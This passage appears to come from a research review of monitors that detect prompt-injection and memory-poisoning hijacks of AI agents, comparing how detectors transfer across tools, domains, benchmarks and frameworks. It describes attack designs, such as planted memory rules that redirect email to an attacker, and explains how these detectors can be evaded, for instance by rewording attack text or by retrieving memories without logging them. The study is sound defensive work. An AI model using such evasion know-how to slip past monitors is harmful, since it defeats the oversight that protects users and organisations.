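The behaviour and combined models are logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs to get a score. The sequence model is a small recurrent network, which updates its internal state after each tool call. The step-embedding model reimplements DriftNet's architecture, because DriftNet's code and weights are not public, but omits the agent's stated reasoning. Its F1 score of 0.973 on held-out tasks is close to DriftNet's, but its results may not hold for DriftNet itself.

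AlignmentCheck is not trained on labelled traces, but its prompt includes a few worked examples, according to Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation. Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's released prompt on every step together with the steps before it, and its standard rule flags the trace if any step is flagged. The documentation also describes an audit of the agent's reasoning, but Abbasi and colleagues left the reasoning field empty, so their version had less information. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) calls the monitor experimental, although Meta uses the wider toolkit in production.

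### Measuring how many tools are new

Abbasi and colleagues calculate tool coverage as

κ = Σ_τ Σₜ 1[aₜ ∈ V] / Σ_τ m(τ)

Here V is the set of tools in the harmless training traces, aₜ is the tool called at step t, and m(τ) is the number of steps in trace τ. The indicator 1[aₜ ∈ V] is 1 if the tool is in V and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the fraction of calls in the trace that use tools in V.

Suppose an office trains a detector on an assistant with the tools `list_messages`, `read_message` and `send_message`. The office then switches to a mail client that keeps `list_messages` but names the other two `open_message` and `dispatch`. In one test trace, the assistant lists the inbox and opens ten emails, which takes 11 calls. In another, it lists the inbox, opens three emails and sends a reply, which takes five. Only two of the 16 calls use a known tool, so coverage is 12.5%, even though one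 of the three tools is unchanged.

Coverage depends only on tool names. A renamed tool counts as new even if it works exactly as before, and coverage doesn't account for even large differences in output between tools with the same name. Coverage is still useful to report because renaming affects a detector that has an input for each tool name.

### Hiding tool names

Abbasi and colleagues hid a random selection of the 103 tool names at test time, so the trained detectors treated those tools as unknown. This lowered coverage without changing the domains, tasks or attacks.

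The sequence model's AUROC fell from 0.936 with all tool names visible to 0.674 with none, and the combined model's fell from 0.879 to 0.787. The behaviour model stayed at 0.830 because it has no input for individual tools. The ranking of the three models therefore reversed, and a buyer who picked the one with the highest standard test score would have got the worst one for an office where every tool is new.

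The models' ranking changed well before every tool was new. At 77.5% coverage the combined model scored 0.853, still ahead of the behaviour model, but at 48.3% it scored 0.825 and the two were practically tied. The sequence model lost its lead over the combined model between those two levels.

As coverage fell from full to zero, thresholds set to catch 80% of attacks in the training data produced far more false positives. The sequence model's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, and the combined model's rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. At zero coverage, most harmless sessions would trigger an alarm, so an analyst would notice the problem quickly.

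AlignmentCheck has no list of known tools, but it uses the meaning of their names. Hiding every tool name lowered its AUROC with Llama from 0.856 to 0.765. This drop probably overstates the effect of switching to a new mail client, whose tools would normally have informative names such as `dispatch`.

### Inputs that training never reached

The main cause is that unknown tools gave the detectors inputs that were absent from their training data. The sequence model represents each known tool by its own list of learned numbers, and all unknown tools by one shared list. Every tool in the training data was known, so the shared list never acquired useful values. When Abbasi and colleagues held out an entire domain, this list pushed the model strongly towards classifying harmless traces as attacks.

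The combined model has a similar problem for a different reason. Before training, the software standardises each tool count by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a tool appears 0.5 times per training trace on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a count of zero becomes −0.5. A trace with only unknown tools has a zero count for every known tool, and each zero turns into a small push towards one verdict or the other. The score can then be written as

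g(τ) = w_B·z_B(τ) + (w_A·c + b)

The first term contains the ten behaviour features and their weights. The bracket contains the standardised zero counts c, their weights and the model's usual constant b, so it has the same value for every trace with only unknown tools. The zero counts contributed between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the model's estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven. Only 10.7% to 15.0% of the training traces had a contribution that large.

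Adding the same amount to every score invalidates a fixed threshold but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking got worse because the model had learned its behaviour weights together with the tool counts. When the tool counts stopped being informative, those weights worked less well than the weights of the model trained on behaviour alone.

Dropout during training partly solves this problem. The researchers replaced each tool name in the sequence model's input with the unknown-tool marker 20% of the time, to make the model less dependent on names. This did not reduce AUROC at full coverage, where it was 0.943. With every name hidden, AUROC was 0.794, compared with 0.674 without dropout. The false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% throughout. For the combined model, they added a copy of the training data with all the tool counts set to zero.

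However, the improved sequence model still scored below the simple behaviour model's 0.830 when every name was hidden. Dropout reduces the drop in performance on new tools, but it doesn't make knowledge of old tools useful for them. The simpler model could be just as good for a company that expects to change its tools often.

### Holding out a whole domain

Hiding tool names is a somewhat artificial test, because the arguments and results still come from familiar tools. It also favours the behaviour model. Two of that model's ten numbers depend on whether a tool's name contains a word such as "send" or "delete", and they apparently stayed the same when the names were hidden. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, where every tool was new and coverage was zero. In each cell below, the left AUROC is for a model trained on all five domains, and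 the right AUROC is for a model not trained on the test domain.

| Test domain | Behaviour model | Combined model | Sequence model | Sequence model with dropout, held out only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.793 → 0.808 | 0.786 → 0.745 | 0.916 → 0.639 | 0.747 |
| Banking | 0.832 → 0.854 | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.915 → 0.736 | 0.848 |
| Web | 0.886 → 0.896 | 0.927 → 0.862 | 0.925 → 0.726 | 0.870 |
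| Email | 0.804 → 0.792 | 0.894 → 0.739 | 0.966 → 0.671 | 0.766 |
| Coding | 0.845 → 0.852 | 0.894 → 0.814 | 0.944 → 0.695 | 0.811 |

The behaviour model's performance hardly changed, and it was the best of these models in every held-out domain. This agrees with the masking experiment, even though the new tools here had their own names, arguments and results. Its remaining advantage comes mostly from the length of tool results, which an attacker can change.

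Detectors that read text did much better. AUROC in held-out domains ranged from 0.904 to 0.959 for the step-embedding model and from 0.980 to 0.996 for the word-frequency model. AlignmentCheck with Llama scored between 0.829 and 0.925. The step-embedding model has no untrained input because its sentence encoder can place an unfamiliar tool name near similar names.

The step-embedding model's threshold still did not hold across domains. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% on the standard test set but 4.6% in the medical domain, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. It missed more attacks in banking and email, where recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0%. Dropout on tool names therefore cannot fully solve the threshold problem, because a change of domain can shift a detector's scores even when all of its inputs have been trained.

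### Why new tasks were easy here

Abbasi and colleagues tested the models on 35 unseen AgentDrift tasks. The combined model's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence model's fell by 0.020, but both changes could be due to chance. A model that used only tool counts scored 0.788 on the new tasks and 0.777 on the standard test.

Zavrak found that the simplest version of MCPShield did much worse on new tasks in RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks and 34 tools. This version receives each tool's name, a number computed from its arguments and the length of its response. Its AUROC was 0.898 when training and test traces could share tasks, but 0.640 when they couldn't. The 0.640 figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs, but the drop is much larger than any that Abbasi and colleagues found for new tasks.

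The difference probably comes from how the two datasets assign tools to tasks. In RAS-Eval, different tasks use different subsets of tools, so a detector can learn to recognise a task from its tools and remember whether traces of that task tend to be attacks. In AgentDrift, the tasks in each domain share a toolset, so tool coverage stays at 100%. The number computed from the arguments may also have helped MCPShield recognise familiar tasks, so tool names may not explain the entire drop. Results on unseen tasks are hard to interpret without knowing the tool coverage.

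Reading the text of arguments and responses made MCPShield more robust to new tasks. One version's AUROC fell only from 0.992 to 0.891, and a set of decision trees using the same kind of text features reached 0.975 on new tasks. But every attacked trace in RAS-Eval came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless traces came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that a detector could have learned that model's writing style, which would raise its score on any split of the data.

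Zavrak's results were weaker on ATBench, a more varied set of traces. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.784, even though the training and test traces came from a random split. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to short sessions and subtle attacks. Unfamiliar tools could be another reason. ATBench has 2,084 tools but only 999 usable traces, so many tools in the test set may never have appeared in training.

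### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on recorded runs from a second benchmark, AgentDojo. Unlike AgentDrift's traces, these come from five language models that actually called tools in simulated environments. The test set has 2,294 traces with a successful attack and 392 with no attack. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools have names that occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage is 7.5%.

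| Detector | AUROC after training on AgentDrift | AUROC after training on other AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. At its training threshold, the combined model flagged 22.5% of the successful attacks and 22.4% of the harmless traces. The drops are much larger than the 8 to 16.5 points Fomin measured for prompt detectors, but more things changed at once than in Fomin's tests.

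New tools alone cannot explain the word-frequency model's low score on AgentDojo. Its AUROC was at least 0.980 in AgentDrift's held-out domains, where coverage was zero, but only 0.520 on AgentDojo, where coverage was slightly higher. The held-out domains shared AgentDrift's generator, attack style and labels, while AgentDojo differed in all three.

The last column of the table is a within-target control. An AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the detector learned patterns that don't apply to the new attacks, that its inputs contain little information about those attacks, or that the new labels are too inconsistent to predict. To distinguish the first cause from the other two, the researchers trained the same designs on four fifths of the AgentDojo data and tested them on user tasks from the remaining fifth. If a design works well there, its inputs and the labels must contain a usable pattern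 that it did not learn from AgentDrift.

The control showed that the sequence, step-embedding and word-frequency models failed to transfer, under a rule whose criteria included an AUROC of at least 0.80. The behaviour model fell short of that minimum, so its ten numbers are probably a weak basis for detecting AgentDojo attacks, whatever the training data. The combined model missed the minimum by 0.003, which is too close for a firm conclusion either way.

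The control makes the task easier than it would be for a company, because the training and test folds share attackers' goals as well as tools. When the researchers held out the goals instead of the user tasks, the behaviour, combined and sequence models scored 0.645 to 0.719, while the word-frequency model still scored 0.987. Some of the gap between the table's columns therefore comes from training on AgentDojo's particular attacks.

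The result also depends on which traces count as negatives. AgentDojo has another 4,987 traces in which the attack failed. When the researchers added these as negatives, AUROC for the detectors trained on AgentDrift rose to between 0.572 and 0.645. The detectors tended to score failed attacks lower than ordinary harmless runs. Something they had learned therefore applied to AgentDojo, but it did not help them distinguish hijacked sessions from normal work.

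### How surface text separates the classes

The word-frequency model detected attacks almost perfectly when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but failed when trained on one and tested on the other. Each benchmark has its own surface patterns, and a detector can learn these without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

The patterns in AgentDrift come from its generator, Llama, which used separate instructions and a worked example for each category. Some of that wording remained in the traces. The token "2026" appears in 74.2% of harmless training traces and 84.8% of those with failed attacks, but in only 4.6% of successful attacks and none of the hard negatives. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also found that an address at one invented domain, `ext-audit.com`, appears in 28.9% of the planted instructions, and that 75.3% of hard negatives mention $5,000.

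Removing one such clue makes little difference because so many remain. Abbasi and colleagues removed digits, names and other identifying details in separate tests, and the word-frequency model's AUROC on AgentDrift changed by at most 0.001. They also made sure that no invented user appeared in both the training and test data, and found no clear drop in any detector's performance. The lookup by user identity shows that a detector could exploit this pattern, but the trained detectors evidently didn't depend on it.

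In AgentDojo, five fixed strings from the attack templates appear in 99.6% of traces with successful attacks and in none of the harmless ones. A program that searched for those strings would have an AUROC of 0.998, higher than any trained detector in the table. It would also flag 94.7% of failed attacks, because it detects the attacker's text and not the agent's response. An attacker could avoid it by rewording the text.

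A near-perfect score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a detector that reads tool results. This includes DriftNet, although Abbasi and colleagues did not test the original DriftNet. A word-frequency baseline is an easy check. If it also scores close to 1, the test can't show that a more complicated detector has learned anything beyond word frequencies.

### Why AlignmentCheck did better

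AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude, without training on either benchmark. The researchers suggest that the other detectors failed because they were trained on a single benchmark. They also point out that AlignmentCheck judges whether each action serves the user's request, which may be closer to what defines a hijacked session.

Those two explanations are hard to separate, because AlignmentCheck is also the only detector in the comparison that receives the user's request. Without the request, a detector has little chance of telling whether the worker or the stranger asked for a contract to be forwarded, unless the text or the address reveals this. Giving a trained detector the request as well would help separate the explanations, as would fine-tuning AlignmentCheck's model on AgentDrift and testing whether it still worked on AgentDojo.

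Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so its developers may have refined it with that benchmark in mind. The prompt scored higher there than on AgentDrift, which was new to it. AgentDrift may instead favour the Llama version, because a Llama 3.3 70B model generated its traces. Llama did better relative to Claude on AgentDrift than on AgentDojo, which is consistent with some familiarity with the traces. The Claude version's 0.934 on AgentDojo avoids that problem but may still reflect tuning of the prompt.

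A good ranking on both benchmarks did not mean that the standard decision rule worked equally well on both.

| Share of traces flagged | AgentDrift, attacked | AgentDrift, not attacked | AgentDojo, successful attack | AgentDojo, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 88.3% | 3.8% |

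With Claude, the false-positive rate was about eight times higher on AgentDrift. Over a quarter of the AgentDrift negatives are hard negatives, which probably explains part of the difference. Synthetic traces can also contain harmless actions that don't quite fit the request, which may be another reason. When Llama reviewed the ordinary harmless traces, it rejected about 10% of them, mostly over whether the agent had completed the task properly. Where attacks are rare, even the lower of the two false-positive rates can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

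AlignmentCheck was fairly good at not flagging failed attacks. It flagged 21.2% of those in AgentDojo with Llama and 6.3% with Claude, compared with 30.8% for the word-frequency model trained on AgentDojo. This makes sense because AlignmentCheck receives the agent's actions but not the planted text.

AlignmentCheck's reliance on the user's request is also a limitation. If the user is the attacker, as with the temporary worker who wants the salary file, the harmful action may be exactly what the user requested. This may be why LlamaFirewall did so little against the scripted user attacks in MT-AgentRisk. AgentDojo contains only indirect injection, so AlignmentCheck's good result there doesn't show whether it can detect attacks by users.

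### One pair of benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, so we don't know whether a detector trained on AgentDojo would do any better on AgentDrift. The benchmarks also differ in so many ways that the experiment can't show which difference matters most. Even their definitions of a successful attack differ. AgentDojo, for example, includes 101 traces from denial-of-service attacks, which count as successful whenever the agent failed to complete the user's task.

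The AgentDojo traces also have limited variety. GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the successful-attack traces, and all five models are old by current standards. The imbalance doesn't explain why the combined model failed, because its AUROC was only 0.486 even when the successful attacks had the same mix of models as the harmless traces.

The change in rankings on new tools is less certain outside AgentDrift. When the researchers held out one AgentDojo suite at a time, the combined model did not consistently fall below the behaviour model. AgentDrift's domains share no tools, which makes each held-out domain an extreme case. Any detector with an untrained input for unknown tools could fail in the same way, but how much this matters will depend on the tools and on the detector's other inputs.

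How much weight the results deserve also depends on when the analyses were planned. The researchers registered their predictions for AlignmentCheck, including that it would transfer, before running it. For most of the other analyses, they already knew roughly what the results would be when they wrote the final plan. They did not predict that the sequence model would fall below the combined model on new tools, and they describe that finding as exploratory.

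## Detectors moved to a new framework or trace format

Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors to new tools, new domains and a new benchmark. An office could also keep its mail client but move its assistant to another agent framework, which has its own standing instructions and log format. There is little direct evidence about how well detectors work after such a move. The closest tests ranged from changing a few lines of the system prompt to changing the framework, model and tasks together.

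### How a framework changes the trace

In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, in two coding frameworks. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single shell tool, while OpenHands gives it separate tools for running commands and for viewing and editing files. The model attempted the same 300 GitHub issues once in each framework, with the same sampling settings and a limit of 100 model calls per attempt.

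The traces were very different between the two frameworks. Qwen3-8B made an average of 73.8 tool calls per attempt in mini-SWE-agent, including 50.4 to read code, and 43.5 in OpenHands, including 17.3 to read code. It solved 1.7% of issues in mini-SWE-agent and 6.4% in OpenHands.

To compare whole traces, the researchers described each attempt with 16 numbers, such as counts of different kinds of step. Each attempt is then a point, and each framework has a cloud of points. Turning one framework's cloud into the other's would require moving the points an average distance of at least 3.81. Some of that distance is due to chance, because even two random halves of the same framework's attempts differ. The distance between halves was 1.48 for mini-SWE-agent and 1.74 for OpenHands, so the distance between the frameworks was 2.19 times the larger of these.

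In a related experiment, the same team counts two groups as clearly separated only when the ratio is at least 3. By that rule, 2.19 is a moderate shift. But each half contained only 150 attempts, and small samples make chance differences larger, which lowers the ratio. For individual numbers, the ratio ranged from 1.95 to 11.5.

A shift like this could easily cause errors in a detector that counts steps. Suppose a developer studies OpenHands traces and sets an alarm for sessions with more than 60 tool calls. The average mini-SWE-agent session has more than that with no attacker present. Zhang and colleagues' data support their conclusion that a monitor calibrated on one framework receives shifted inputs on the other. But they didn't test a detector, and one that relies on other features might be unaffected. The tools also changed with the framework, and the largest differences were in reading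 code, where the tools differ most.

### A memory-poisoning detector in several set-ups

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector for attacks that plant a rule in an agent's memory. The agent later looks up the rule with a memory tool and then redirects an email to the attacker.

The detector is a trained classifier, but it behaves like a rule that flags any session with a memory lookup before a sent email. It flagged all 1,713 harmless sessions with that pattern and none of the 2,647 without it. A lookup table of the 22 input combinations in its training data performed just as well.

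Leong first tested whether the pattern depends on the wording of the system prompt. One version of the agent called GPT-5.1 in a plain loop, and the other added LangChain-style instructions. The pattern appeared in 99.2% of attack sessions with the plain prompt and in 100% with the added instructions. Both versions used the same loop and tools, so this shows only that the pattern persists when the prompt changes. Leong labels the result exploratory because the experiment was planned with LangChain's own agent software and OpenAI's Assistants service.

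In a second test, which did change the framework, Leong trained the classifier on LangGraph sessions, froze it, and applied it to sessions from the plain loop. It caught 186 of 188 successful attacks (98.9%), even though the models were also newer than those in the training data. The attack design stayed the same, however. The test also had almost no negative sessions, so it measures recall but not false positives.

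Leong then ran a separate replication in LangGraph. With GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 39 of 60 sessions, and the classifier flagged all 39. Leong presents this as the work's first evidence that the pattern persists in a genuine agent framework. But the classifier's training sessions also came from LangGraph, so the replication is weaker evidence of transfer than the test on the plain loop.

The replication also had to include a framework that fetches memories without a tool call from the agent. Leong planned to use the file search in OpenAI's Assistants, but an institutional gateway blocked the service. Leong instead used the open-source search library FAISS to find stored records and inserted them into the prompt. The attack succeeded in 57 of 60 sessions, and the classifier flagged none of the 57. This result follows almost directly from the design, since the log contained no memory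 lookup for the classifier to use. But if an office switches to a framework that retrieves memories automatically, this detector could stop working without any error message unless the framework logs those retrievals.

Even when the log contains the lookup, someone has to map the tool names to ones the classifier recognises. In one experiment, the attacker's goal was to have a document shared instead of an email sent. The classifier flagged none of the 37 successful attacks until Leong configured it to treat `share_document` as `send_email`, and then it flagged all 37.

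The detector flags too much harmless work to be used on its own. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address and then writes to that colleague leaves the same pattern as the attack. In LangGraph, the classifier flagged all 60 harmless sessions that used memory. In a larger test with 13 models and 4,160 harmless sessions, it flagged 24.7% when looking things up was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. Leong also tried raising an alarm only when the recipient was outside the company, but this still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors. Leong has therefore withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter.

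The high recall is less impressive because a rule that flags every lookup followed by an email will do so on any framework that records both events, whether or not there is an attack. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini produced this pattern in all 20 attack sessions but never sent anything to the attacker.

### From Claude Code to a small Python framework

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of trained attack detectors in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 working in the command-line version of Claude Code. Besides the usual trace, they recorded system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. They then recorded 592 sessions of a different model, Devstral 2, in a small Python framework they had written.

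Each detector was trained on Claude Code sessions from one of five attack families, such as credential theft, and then scored sessions from the same family in the new framework. The table gives the average AUROC and the lowest and highest results for a single family.

| Detector | What it receives | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | 86 numbers from the trace and system calls | 0.842 | 0.718–0.995 |
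| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | The same 86 numbers | 0.662 | 0.418–1.000 |
| Qwen3-80B as a judge, with two examples | A text summary of the trace and system calls | 0.998 | 0.993–1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | A text summary of the system calls | 0.849 | 0.605–1.000 |

The 86 numbers are counts and ratios that don't depend on tool names, so renamed tools can't explain TabPFN's poor result. King and colleagues traced it mainly to the number of different temporary files used in a session. Claude Code always creates some for its own housekeeping, so the count was above zero in every training session. The Python framework keeps tool results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of its sessions. TabPFN therefore received a value that was absent from its training data. Something similar happened when Abbasi and colleagues gave their detectors unknown tools, but here the unfamiliar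 value came from the framework rather than the agent's tools or the attack.

XGBoost received the same zeros but did much better. King and colleagues suggest that decision trees can ignore one misleading number more easily than TabPFN can. XGBoost also benefited from combining the trace with system calls. On command injection, where an attack makes the agent run a harmful command, its AUROC was 0.464 with the trace alone, 0.618 with system calls alone and 0.941 with both.

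These results make it plausible that a detector can keep working after a change of framework, but they don't measure how much performance it loses because of the change. The model and many of the tasks changed too, and King and colleagues trained no detectors on the new sessions for comparison. The new sessions may also be easier to classify. The Qwen judge scored 0.998 on them but only 0.810 on Claude Code sessions when its examples came from other families of attack. The different examples explain part of that gap, but it is hard to attribute a near-perfect score to robustness alone.

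The new test set is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 367 successful attacks come from 13 scenarios, and its harmless sessions come from seven task designs. The standard errors are about 0.10 for XGBoost and Llama and 0.17 for TabPFN. The researchers report only AUROC for this test, so an office still wouldn't know whether a threshold chosen on Claude Code would work elsewhere.

In the same study, the rule-based detector Falco flagged every Claude Code session, harmless or not. Falco is a widely used security tool with rules for ordinary Linux servers, where opening a shell or writing a hidden file is suspicious. Claude Code does such things routinely, so a threshold suited to servers fails on it.

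### ATBench for OpenClaw and Codex

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of trace detectors with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The paper also uses ATBench, the varied set of traces on which Zavrak's classifiers did poorly. AgentDoG labels a whole trace unsafe if the agent behaved unsafely at any step, even if the agent's final reply looks harmless. It can also identify where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted.

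In this scheme, the risk can come from a malicious user, a planted instruction, a compromised tool or the agent's own mistake. An unsafe trace may therefore contain no attack, so a score on ATBench doesn't measure attack detection alone.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex*, extended ATBench to OpenClaw and Codex. They first revised the list of risks for each product. ATBench-Claw covers risks such as mixed-up sessions, malicious skills and messages sent to the wrong channel. ATBench-Codex covers coding risks such as harmful shell commands and instructions planted in a repository. They then used the existing ATBench generator to produce matching synthetic traces, which imitate work in the two products instead of recording it.

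The researchers ran the same detectors on both sets. They published accuracy, F1 and recall, from which the false-positive rates in the table can be calculated. All figures are percentages except F1.

| Detector | F1, Claw | F1, Codex | Recall, Claw | Recall, Codex | False-positive rate, Claw | False-positive rate, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B | 0.896 | 0.838 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 21 | 28 |
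| Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 0.865 | 0.771 | 87.5 | 78.8 | 22 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.823 | 0.552 | 76.4 | 39.2 | 13 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.734 | 0.490 | 60.0 | 34.0 | 5 | 5 |

AgentDoG's recall hardly changed between ATBench-Claw and ATBench-Codex. Its F1 was lower on Codex partly because it raised more false alarms and partly because only 50% of the traces there are unsafe, compared with about 59% in ATBench-Claw. With the same recall and false-positive rate, that difference alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.87. The higher share of unsafe traces in ATBench-Claw also makes some scores look better than they are. A detector that flagged every trace there would have an F1 of 0.74, slightly higher than Llama Guard 4's.

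The other three detectors also lost recall, and Llama 3.3 70B lost almost half of its recall. The comparison doesn't show that the framework caused the drop, because the subject matter, risks, tools and trace layout all changed together. Yang and colleagues also didn't train a detector on one set and test it on the other. AgentDoG has an advantage on both sets because its developers and the benchmarks' creators use the same risk classification.

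Detectors' accuracy can still vary widely between benchmarks after the traces are converted to a common format. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the traces of six benchmarks into one format before testing their own detector and 19 other systems. AgentDoG 4B had an F1 of 90.3 on HINTBench but only 49.0 on OpenAgentSafety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored only 52.0 on OpenAgentSafety, so much of the gap probably comes from that benchmark's cases or labels. Log format is an unlikely cause, because it was the same for every benchmark.

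In the same comparison, the later detector from *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) scored 3.4 points higher than the original on ATBench, the developers' preferred benchmark, but 9.3 points lower on R-Judge, an older one. This is a reason for caution about *AgentDoG2* (2026), which reports better F1 for four of five model variants on both ATBench and a newer set, ATBench-Pro.

A framework also determines when the detector runs. One framework might send it each finished session, while another might run it before every tool call. *StepGuard* (2026) compared these two uses and found that AgentDoG 4B was better than its base model at judging whole traces but worse at judging single steps. A team that moved AgentDoG from reviewing logs to approving actions could lose the benefit of its training, even if the tools and the text stayed the same.

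*AgentDoG 1.5* tests a third position, just before the agent's final reply. On three benchmarks, its 4B model reduced the number of unsafe results delivered from 9 to 3 out of 16, from 109 to 70 out of 260, and from 33 to 15 out of 35. This position requires only one check per reply, but the tool calls have already run by then.

### One safety case in several formats

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, tried to train a detector that depends less on format. They took 1,000 cases from public collections of harmful and harmless prompts and had a language model rewrite them in other forms. If the temporary worker from the earlier example wants the salary file, the same harm could appear as a direct request, a reply that reveals the salaries, a conversation over several turns, a trace in which one agent opens the file, or a trace in which several agents pass the job along.

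The team trained a small detector on these versions with three losses, quantities that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = L_cls + α·L_ctr + L_cal

The first, L_cls, is the ordinary penalty for labelling a version wrongly. The second pulls together the detector's internal representations of the same case. If zᵢ is the list of numbers that represents version i, its contribution is

−(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/T) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/T) ]

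The set P(i) contains the other versions of the same case with the same label, and p runs over them. The sum over a also includes versions of other cases, and T is a constant. The loss is small when the salary request and the salary trace have similar representations and unrelated cases have different ones. The constant α sets the weight of this loss.

The third loss, L_cal, concerns confidence. Let cᵢ be the detector's confidence in its verdict on one version, and let rᵢ be the average probability that it gives the correct label on the other versions. The penalty is

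λ₁·max(0, cᵢ − rᵢ − δ₁)² + λ₂·max(0, rᵢ − cᵢ − δ₂)²

For example, suppose the detector is 95% confident about a trace but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% in the other formats. With a tolerance δ₁ of 0.05, the penalty is λ₁ × 0.30², or 0.09λ₁. The researchers set λ₁ higher than λ₂ because they consider unjustified confidence more dangerous than unnecessary doubt, which a human reviewer can resolve.

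The finished detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 56.57 F1 points higher than its base model on ATBench. It came close to GPT-5.2, but AgentDoG 4B scored higher. Across ATBench and two benchmarks of compliance with written policies, the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy shrank by 35.41 points. On six collections of ordinary prompts and replies, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average, so the new training did little harm to the detector's performance on its original task.

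The base model, Qwen3Guard, classifies prompts and replies, so the 56.57-point gain includes the benefit of training on any agent traces at all, which may account for most of it. Comparing UniGuard with the same model trained on the same examples, but with only the first loss, would isolate the benefit of aligning the versions.

Pham and colleagues reasonably describe ATBench as having an unseen schema, meaning that it records tool calls in a layout absent from training. Their result is encouraging for a company whose logs look different from the training data. But a new framework can also change what the agent does and what gets logged. Qwen3-8B made 30 more tool calls per attempt in mini-SWE-agent, and rewriting its traces in the style of OpenHands would not remove those extra calls. Reformatting also can't restore a memory lookup that the framework never logged.

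UniGuard's training traces also came from a language model that imitated common agent frameworks. They therefore lacked the cache files, failed calls and other by-products of running software that caused problems for TabPFN.

### The missing matched test

There appears to be no published test in which an attack detector is trained on traces from one framework and tested on traces from another, with the model, tools, tasks and attacks kept the same.

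*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a detector still works in a new framework. Its detector receives each action an agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. Chen, Hu and Wang trained it on traces from their own software for running agents, then tested it with both that software and LangChain. With two models and the same test set, its accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 90.5%, so changing the framework made little difference.

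This is good evidence that such a detector can transfer, but the detector isn't specifically for attacks. Many of its cases concern whether a legitimate action needs the user's approval, and only 27.7% of the main test set calls for a refusal. The detector could therefore miss more of the cases that call for refusal while its overall accuracy stayed steady. It also receives every action in one fixed JSON layout, so the test probably shows more about how it handles changes in the agent's behaviour than how it handles unfamiliar log formats.

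*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a related change, from simulated to real tool responses, using probes that look for hacking requests. Probes trained on simulated responses kept most of their performance on traces where the tools actually ran. This is reassuring because many datasets in this field are synthetic, but the test didn't involve a new framework. Training on more varied sources also helped. Adding traces from deployment and outside vendors raised one probe's score on held-out traces from those sources by 0.138 on a version of AUROC, and lowered its score on the original kind of trace by only 0.007.

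The table grades the main tests by what they changed. Only two moved a trained attack detector to another running framework, and both also changed the agent's model.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong, two prompts | Wording of the system prompt | Model, loop, tools and attack | Pattern present in 99–100% of attacks, but also in all harmless tasks that used memory |
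| Pham and colleagues, ATBench | Trace format and the cases themselves | The safe or unsafe decision | F1 up 56.57 points on the base model |
| Yang and colleagues, Claw and Codex | Simulated product, tools, risks and trace format | Trace generator | AgentDoG's F1 0.896 and 0.838 |
| Chen and colleagues, *Safety Sentry* | Framework, and separately the model | Test set and input layout | Accuracy 88.4–90.5%, but not an attack detector |
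| Leong, LangGraph to a plain loop | Framework and models | Attack design | 186 of 188 successful attacks caught |
| King and colleagues | Framework, model and many tasks | Families of attack | Average AUROC from 0.662 to 0.998 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Framework and tools | Model and tasks | Traces shifted, no detector tested |

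## Experiments that change one cue and watch the detector

A detector's score shows how often it was right, but not whether it relied on shortcuts such as the generator templates, fixed attack strings and dataset-specific features described earlier. To test whether a detector depends on one of these cues, a researcher can change only that cue and see whether the verdict changes.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, turn this idea into an audit with three levels.

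| Question | What a "yes" shows |
|---|---|
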